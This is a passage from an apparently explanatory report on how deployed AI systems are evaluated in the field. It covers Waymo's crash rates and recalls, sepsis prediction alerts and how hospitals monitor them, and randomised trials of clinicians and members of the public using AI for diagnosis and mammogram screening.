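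That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, or 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo had 14 injury crashes, a rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. Injury severity was unknown in another seven Waymo crashes. If all seven had injured somebody, the rate would still have been about 72% lower.

The injury results look much like Waymo's, but the rates behind them are quite different.

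| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Human benchmark, Waymo | Waymo's cars, 2021–2024, IIHS | Human drivers, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

The institute's rates for Waymo are lower partly because its researchers did not count crashes in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Its human rates are lower because it did not correct for unreported crashes and used whole urban areas. Its San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city itself. As a result, the two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. For crashes of all severities in San Francisco, the institute found a reduction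 of only 35%.

Waymo still does much better than human drivers under both methods, and their agreement is more convincing because they are likely to have different errors. The institute's overall figure also holds up after adjusting for where Waymo drove. Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix, while the human total is weighted towards Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there changes the reductions to 67% for all crashes and 79% for injury crashes.

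IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives one exception, Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers (the study rounds it to 3%). That figure comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and calculates 84% fewer injury crashes there.

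The study is not fully independent of the company. It uses Waymo's mileage figures and crash accounts that companies write and partly redact. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read accounts of this kind and classify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Jang suspects that the company's framing influenced the model's answers. The institute's human readers may have been harder to mislead, but nobody has tested them in the same way.

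Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures somebody. Waymo answers that its airbags inflate whether or not the car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument against the claim that empty cars explain the whole result. But a passenger who wants to know the risk of a ride would still need crash rates for occupied cars, and Waymo does not publish the miles needed to calculate them.

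None of these results covers other companies. Cruise, a rival, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported, but it did not publish the mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report miles by month and place.

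### What the record shows about deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive this far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher:

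$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from their study. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. After one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 578 million. Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, so the three or so serious crashes may include fatal ones.

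The national death rate is also a poor comparison for taxis that stay on city streets. The institute's data allow a closer one. Human drivers in its study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts each driver in a fatal crash, so it can't be compared directly with the national rate of 1.09 deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had a 33% chance of doing the same over that distance, so the record is hardly evidence that the cars are safer.

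At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in none or one, their rate would be lower than the human rate at 95% confidence, but two would fall just short. This comparison probably still favors Waymo, because its cars drive on slower roads. In the institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. People driving only on such roads would probably have fewer than six fatal crashes over that distance.

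Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it publishes no separate result for them. Its record supports a claim about serious injuries, but not yet one about deaths.

Showing that a fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes many more miles than showing that it is equally safe. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, a difference just large enough to rule out chance at 95% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that estimates like this rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. A reduction of 80% or more would take far fewer miles to show.

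Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results from the company's own study are promising, but testing the software on crashes that people caused can't reveal a mistake that only the software makes.

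Rarer failures would take far too long to measure by observation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that when a software failure would be very serious, engineers often demand failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the paper. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single system. Observation can provide evidence about road deaths only because they are much more common. A car that averages 25 miles per hour and matches the human death rate has a death about once in 3.7 million hours, some 270 times as often as once in a billion hours.

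There is a simple way to see how little a clean record predicts. Suppose an evaluator knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time $t$ without failing, and at the start considered every failure rate equally plausible. The chance that it runs for a further time $s$ without failing is then

$$P(\text{no failure in } s) = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

When $s$ equals $t$, the chance is one half, so a clean record of 271 million miles would justify only even odds of another 271 million clean miles. But evaluators also have design reviews and test results from before the cars went on the road. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's problem to include this earlier evidence. The reworked calculation measures how much the miles add to what the developer could already claim. It requires fewer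 miles, but only if the earlier evidence justifies the confidence placed in it.

### School buses, closed lanes and police signals

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta and Austin, witnesses or cameras recorded Waymo's cars driving past such buses. Waymo issued a recall in late 2025, which for a driverless car can mean formally admitting a defect and then updating the software. It had updated the whole fleet by November of that year. Several months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, most of the incidents happened after the fix.

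Two more recalls followed on November 30, 2026, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. The other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. In another case, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, saying that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

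These faults are compatible with the crash results. Suppose, for illustration, that a Waymo meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes it 5% of the time, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars would meet about 27,000 stopped buses, illegally pass about 1,360 of them and injure one or two children. The cars actually had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, so the fault would raise the total by less than 1%, which is too little to detect from the crash rate. Schools would still not accept one car in 20 illegally passing a stopped bus.

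A per-mile average hides a fault like this because most miles contain no school bus. The fault is better measured per encounter with a stopped bus, and faults in handling closed lanes and police signals are also better measured per encounter.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. Waymo says that the 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If the incidents were independent, that record would still be compatible with almost one in four such incidents leading to a collision. Three of them happened on a single day, so they may not have been independent.

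Faults like these can affect every car running the same version of Waymo's software, so thousands of cars may repeat them under the same conditions. A human driver who ignores a school bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so. One update can correct all the cars at once, but the school-bus recall suggests that installing an update is not enough, and that somebody has to count the incidents afterwards to check whether it worked.

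The freeway recall also shows why a good record on city streets is not evidence of safety on new roads. Waymo's comparison excludes freeway driving from both the Waymo and the human data because its cars have not driven far enough on freeways. Millions of miles in city traffic can't reveal whether a taxi will enter a closed lane at freeway speed, just as a benchmark can't reveal how a system handles requests the benchmark leaves out. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the institute's areas happened on freeways, but that figure doesn't show how a driverless car will behave there.

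Waymo's record has the same problem of combining versions. The 271.3 million miles cover software and hardware from 2020 to 2026, which the company pools because smaller groups would give less certain results. It says the figures measure its overall effect on road safety, and that a separate safety case, which it completes before release, supports the claim that a particular version is safe enough.

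### Koopman's objections and Waymo's answers

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written several books on automated vehicle safety, argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that companies often choose unsuitable comparisons. They may count only crashes in which their car was mostly at fault, or only insurance claims that led to a payment, or they may compare their cars' record in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones. He also thinks safety involves much more than the overall rate of harm, because a fleet can reduce crashes and still shift risk onto other people, drive negligently, or behave in ways that destroy public trust.

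Waymo's main comparison avoids the most obvious baseline errors, since it includes crashes regardless of fault and adjusts for location. But its human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted people. Waymo defends this by saying that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It has also compared its cars with a better group, human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, but only on insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than that group and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

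Teoh and colleagues accept the average driver as a useful baseline, but they warn that a driverless car isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. A passenger who never drinks and drives might reasonably ask whether a Waymo is safer than she is, and she can't find out from the published crash rates.

By Waymo's figures, its cars' rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 93% below the benchmark, and the rates for cyclists and motorcyclists were 86% and 82% below. The insurers' data include too few crashes to confirm the result for cyclists. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high. To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so its comparison would miss a crash in which a Waymo braked without reason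 and two cars behind it swerved into each other.

The objection about negligent driving is harder to answer with crash data. Waymo declines to say who was at fault in its crashes, because fault is a legal question. Jang has some indirect evidence in Waymo's favour. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles from all companies hit the car in front only about 12% as often as another car hit them. In the institute's study, two of Waymo's 19 front-to-rear crashes were two-car crashes in which the Waymo ran into the other car. But passing a stopped school bus is negligent even when no child is there, and neither set of figures includes it.

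Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, takes the opposite view from Koopman. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he said people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles instead of a single viral video. He is right that it takes such data to show whether driverless taxis reduce injuries overall. But NHTSA didn't need a crash rate to investigate the school-bus incidents, because it was enough to know that the cars kept doing something that will eventually kill a child.

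### What simulation and track tests found

Testers can look directly for faults such as driving past stopped buses. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two tests they developed at the University of Michigan. They tried the tests mainly on Autoware.Universe, free driving software that many researchers use. The results show what the tests can find, but they are not evidence about Waymo, whose software is probably much better.

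The first test, which resembles a driving exam, covers 14 skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. For the cut-in, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded them by how hard the car would have to brake. They sampled more of the difficult cases and ran each sampled case three times in simulation. A single collision meant the software failed the skill.

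Autoware passed six of the 14. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and oncoming vehicles that had strayed into its lane in 71%. When it had to turn left across traffic, it crashed in only 2.6% of runs, a weakness that a short test drive would probably have missed. Such details would take even longer to show up in field data. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, far too few to show how the cars respond at each level of difficulty.

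The second test puts the software through whole trips in simulated traffic, and solves part of a problem that benchmarks for language models have not solved. Liu and colleagues first built an ordinary version of the traffic and checked it against real crashes. Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, while real ones in Michigan had 3.00. They then trained some of the simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments, so that crashes happened much more often. Because they knew how much more common each move had become, they could correct for it. With $Q$ again standing for test conditions, $P$ for ordinary use and $h$ for harm, here a crash,

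$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[h\,\frac{P}{Q}\right].$$

If a sudden cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash that results from it counts as one thousandth of a crash. This weighting makes it possible to estimate the ordinary crash rate from a worst-case test, with far fewer miles than normal driving would need. For Autoware, the estimate was one crash in about 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

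The test also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, and its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues told them. On the physical track, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 on two skills, and it passed both. They intended this only to show that the method works with real cars.

The correction depends on a realistic $P$. Michigan's simulated town has roundabouts and traffic lights, and the tests covered daytime driving in dry weather with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. If a simulation has no police officers directing traffic, it leaves out crashes caused by disobeying them, and the estimated crash rate will be too low by an unknown amount. Testers can use field incidents to decide what to add to the simulation.

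Testers now know to include stopped school buses. Waymo could give each new version of its software 300 independent encounters with a stopped bus, in different streets, light and traffic. A version that drove past 5% of buses would almost certainly fail at least once. If it stopped every time, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1% per encounter. Waymo's 271.3 million miles of driving can't establish such a bound without a count of the buses its cars met. For the bound to apply on public roads, the staged encounters would have to resemble those in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says that it evaluates every new version before release. If so, its 2025 fix presumably passed those checks, and NHTSA is now asking why so many of the reports came after the fix.

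## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: from prediction accuracy to patient outcomes

A driverless taxi's crash record is a direct measure of how safely it drives. But a sepsis alert helps a patient only if a doctor or nurse acts on it, so its predictions can be accurate without saving anyone. When staff act on an alert, their treatment also changes the outcomes that researchers would use to check the predictions.

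Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Prompt antibiotics improve the chance of survival, but the early signs are easy to miss. Many hospitals therefore use software that calculates a risk score for each patient from the electronic health record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

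### What Epic reported and what Michigan found

Epic Systems sells health record software to more than half of US hospitals. It built its first sepsis model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

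In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on patients from outside the developer's data. The model's AUC was only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

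Most of the correct alerts added little. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, and doctors gave all but 183 of them antibiotics in time anyway. Only about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged had sepsis that doctors were not already treating promptly.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that Singh attributed the gap between Epic's results and the study's to different definitions of sepsis, not to an error in Epic's analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and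 left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

A model built on Epic's definition of sepsis can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and its inputs included antibiotics. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to be AUC values, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing.

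### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested tuned copies on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

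| Health system | AUC | Threshold score (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis), so its predictions didn't rely only on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold, because the threshold that caught 60% of cases at Michigan was less than half the one that caught 60% at Emory.

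The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model gives no reliable score during the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to 42%.

The definition of sepsis still affects the results. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system without showing clinicians its scores. Across three standard definitions, the number of sepsis cases among 198,494 encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only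 scores from before the first lactate order.

Researchers also have to decide whether to evaluate a model by patient or by individual prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), using 31,951 stays at three other hospitals. To evaluate by patient, they took the model's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one, but it overstated the model's performance because it ignored false alerts from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

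Hospitals often silence further alerts about a patient for some hours to avoid overloading staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. They used an untuned copy of the model, and a tuned one would probably do better. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should still test the model with the same silencing period, since staff will use it that way.

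A good result in these studies is not evidence that the alert saves lives, because Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure its effect on deaths, and the silent tests could not have affected anyone's treatment.

### TREWS: did clinicians respond, and did fewer patients die?

Researchers at Johns Hopkins studied what happened after alerts from their Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts the clinician to open the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) followed the system at five hospitals for two years. TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 6.7% of them, including 82% of the 9,805 with sepsis.

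Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the patients flagged by TREWS, and on 73% within three hours. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. The paper attributes much of this difference to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them.

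In Henry and colleagues' study, patients with sepsis whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic ordered 1.85 hours sooner after the alert than patients whose clinicians dismissed or ignored it. A companion study compared deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between the patients, those whose clinicians promptly confirmed the alert were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

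These studies provide much more direct evidence about safety and patient outcomes than an AUC does, but none of them randomly assigned clinicians to confirm alerts promptly. The patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed may already have had a better chance of survival. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when a patient with sepsis lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways.

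A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 12% of patients with obvious sepsis die and 22% of those with complicated sepsis, however clinicians respond to the alert. If 80% of the promptly confirmed cases are obvious but only 50% of the others are, 14% of the first group and 17% of the second will die. The death rates would differ by three percentage points even though the alert saved nobody. The published figure is already adjusted for the differences researchers could measure, so only unmeasured ones could produce it in this way.

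The comparison also covers only patients whom TREWS flagged. It can show that a prompt response was associated with fewer deaths, but not how many patients would have died in a hospital without the alert, where some doctors would have recognised sepsis just as early. It also doesn't count possible harm to patients without sepsis. About half of the 10,644 patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed did not later meet the study's criteria for sepsis. Some may have received antibiotics they didn't need, although the clinicians may sometimes have been right and the criteria wrong. One of the two lead researchers, Suchi Saria, also holds a position at Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company.

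Comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduces a sepsis alert does not show whether the alert reduced them. Hospitals often introduce an alert as part of a wider campaign that includes training and new treatment rules, which might also reduce deaths. Death rates may have been falling already, or the hospital may have begun to admit healthier patients.

A randomised trial can separate the alert's effect from these other causes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, describes a single-centre trial in Thailand that assigned groups of patients to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. This is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment there, but prompt antibiotics are only a surrogate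 measure for survival. Only three of the 11 studies examined anything other than the accuracy of the predictions.

### How a working alert can look worse

Once a hospital starts using an alert, its staff can compare the predictions with what happens to patients. This comparison can mislead them if the alert changes the treatment.

Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the model flags 60 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, is 60%. Doctors treat those 60 and prevent 30 of them from deteriorating. In the records, 70 patients deteriorated, including 30 the model had flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 30/70, or 43%. The model is as accurate as before, but its measured sensitivity fell because the patients helped by its alerts no longer count as cases it caught.

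In general, if the true sensitivity is $s$ and treatment saves a share $e$ of the flagged patients, the measured sensitivity is

$$s_{\text{measured}} = \frac{s(1-e)}{1-se}.$$

Successful treatment can make a sepsis model look less accurate, because patients saved by treatment are counted as false alarms. Suppose a model flags 300 patients, 60 of whom would have the predicted outcome without treatment. If treatment prevents it in 30 of them, the share of alerts that appear correct drops from 20% to 10%. Measured sensitivity also falls, and it would be zero if treatment saved every flagged patient. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off and lose the 30 patients its alerts had helped save out of every 300 flagged.

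Alerts can also make a sepsis model's measured sensitivity too high. The definition used by Wong and colleagues counts patients as having sepsis only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the patient then counts as a case that the model predicted. If this happened to 20 flagged patients in the example, and treatment prevented no cases, the measured sensitivity would rise from 60% to 67% (80/120).

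Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results. A large distortion is less likely because they found that sepsis was about as common after the switch to the new version as before, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

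Monitoring can still work under certain conditions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022), by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends checking accuracy among patients with similar characteristics and risk scores. If doctors leave untreated some patients with a predicted risk of 20%, and about 20% of those untreated patients deteriorate, the prediction was accurate for them.

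This check needs one of two assumptions. The first is that doctors' choice of whom to treat depends only on information in the records, so treated and untreated patients with the same records are comparable. The second is that any unrecorded differences between untreated patients and the rest stay the same over time. Under the second assumption, the hospital can't be sure how accurate the model is, but can still detect a drop in accuracy. Growing trust in the alert can undermine both approaches. In simulations, doctors who trusted a model too much could delay the discovery that it had deteriorated. If they treat nearly everyone it flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain for comparison.

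### Drift

A model can also become less accurate when the hospital changes, for example when it starts treating different kinds of patients. This is called drift. The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that opened a cancer centre might therefore see the model's accuracy fall even if the software stayed the same.

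Changes in how a hospital keeps records can also distort a model's scores. The copy of Epic's model that Dutta and colleagues tested treats a blank entry for oxygen supply as room air. If a software update moved that entry to a new field, the model would score patients on oxygen as though they were breathing room air. Changes in medical practice can distort scores too, because a high lactate result means something different where doctors test only patients who worry them than where they test everyone with a fever.

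Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy every week for five and a half months and found no drift. This is reassuring for a short period in which nobody changed the model, but hospitals use these models for much longer. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model, which was developed on data that ended a decade earlier.

### How a hospital can monitor an alert

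A recent review found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release, so monitoring mostly falls to hospitals. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. For each system, the hospital writes down what it will measure and when, who must act if a measure changes, and what that person must do. The measures cover whether the software is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether patients and clinicians benefit.

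For a sepsis alert, staff could check every day that scores arrive on time and that no input has suddenly gone blank. This takes little effort and would catch the missing oxygen entries within hours. Checking accuracy takes longer because someone has to establish which patients had sepsis. Statisticians therefore advise testing separately for changes in the incoming data, which software can detect without any diagnoses, and for a loss of accuracy, which requires doctors to review a sample of cases.

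Each test should have a known rate of false alarms and enough cases to detect a change that matters. If 20% of flagged patients normally have sepsis, doctors would need to review about 85 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 18% would take about 2,400 reviews. A hospital that repeats such a test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, unless it sets a stricter standard for each test.

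IHI's *AI Monitoring*, guidance from a group of health organisations, adds that hospitals should track whether clinicians use a tool as intended. In its example, a model for predicting readmission had an acceptable AUC but was wrong about most of the patients it flagged as high-risk. Staff who get ten such alerts a week, of which only one or two are correct, soon learn to ignore them. IHI also says that most organisations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that few have the staff or money to measure effects on patients thoroughly. Keyes and colleagues also name cost as an obstacle for hospitals with limited resources.

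Measuring whether patients benefit is the hardest part, because the hospital needs to know what would have happened without the alert. It could introduce a new version one ward at a time, in random order, and compare deaths and antibiotic use between wards that have it and wards still waiting. This would also count patients who took antibiotics unnecessarily, whom a sensitivity check leaves out. A single hospital may have too few deaths for a clear answer, so several would have to run the same comparison and combine their results.

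## Clinicians working with AI: field trials in screening and primary care

A doctor who uses an accurate model does not necessarily become as accurate as the model. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Nobody could have predicted the physicians' score from the model's score alone, so researchers have to study the people who use a system as well as the system itself.

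### Information lost between person and model

Members of the public make even less use of a model's medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Each group gave 600 answers.

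When given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

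In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had not told them enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Users also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. About a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those users finally listed, which is only slightly better than choosing at random. The models also made errors of their own. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

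Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones.

Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the trial shows that using these models instead of their usual sources made people worse at naming a relevant condition. But the participants were pretending to be ill, and somebody in real pain may describe it differently. The models are also old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but the models in the study could already produce most of the correct answers, so a higher score on a medical exam would not show that the problem has gone away.

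### Mammograms read with AI

Reading a mammogram involves no conversation, and the person using the AI is an expert. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. For the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

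The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). The difference could easily be due to chance, as the expert panel's position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes.

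The trial used a non-inferiority design, which tested only whether AI-supported reading increased the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met this criterion. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

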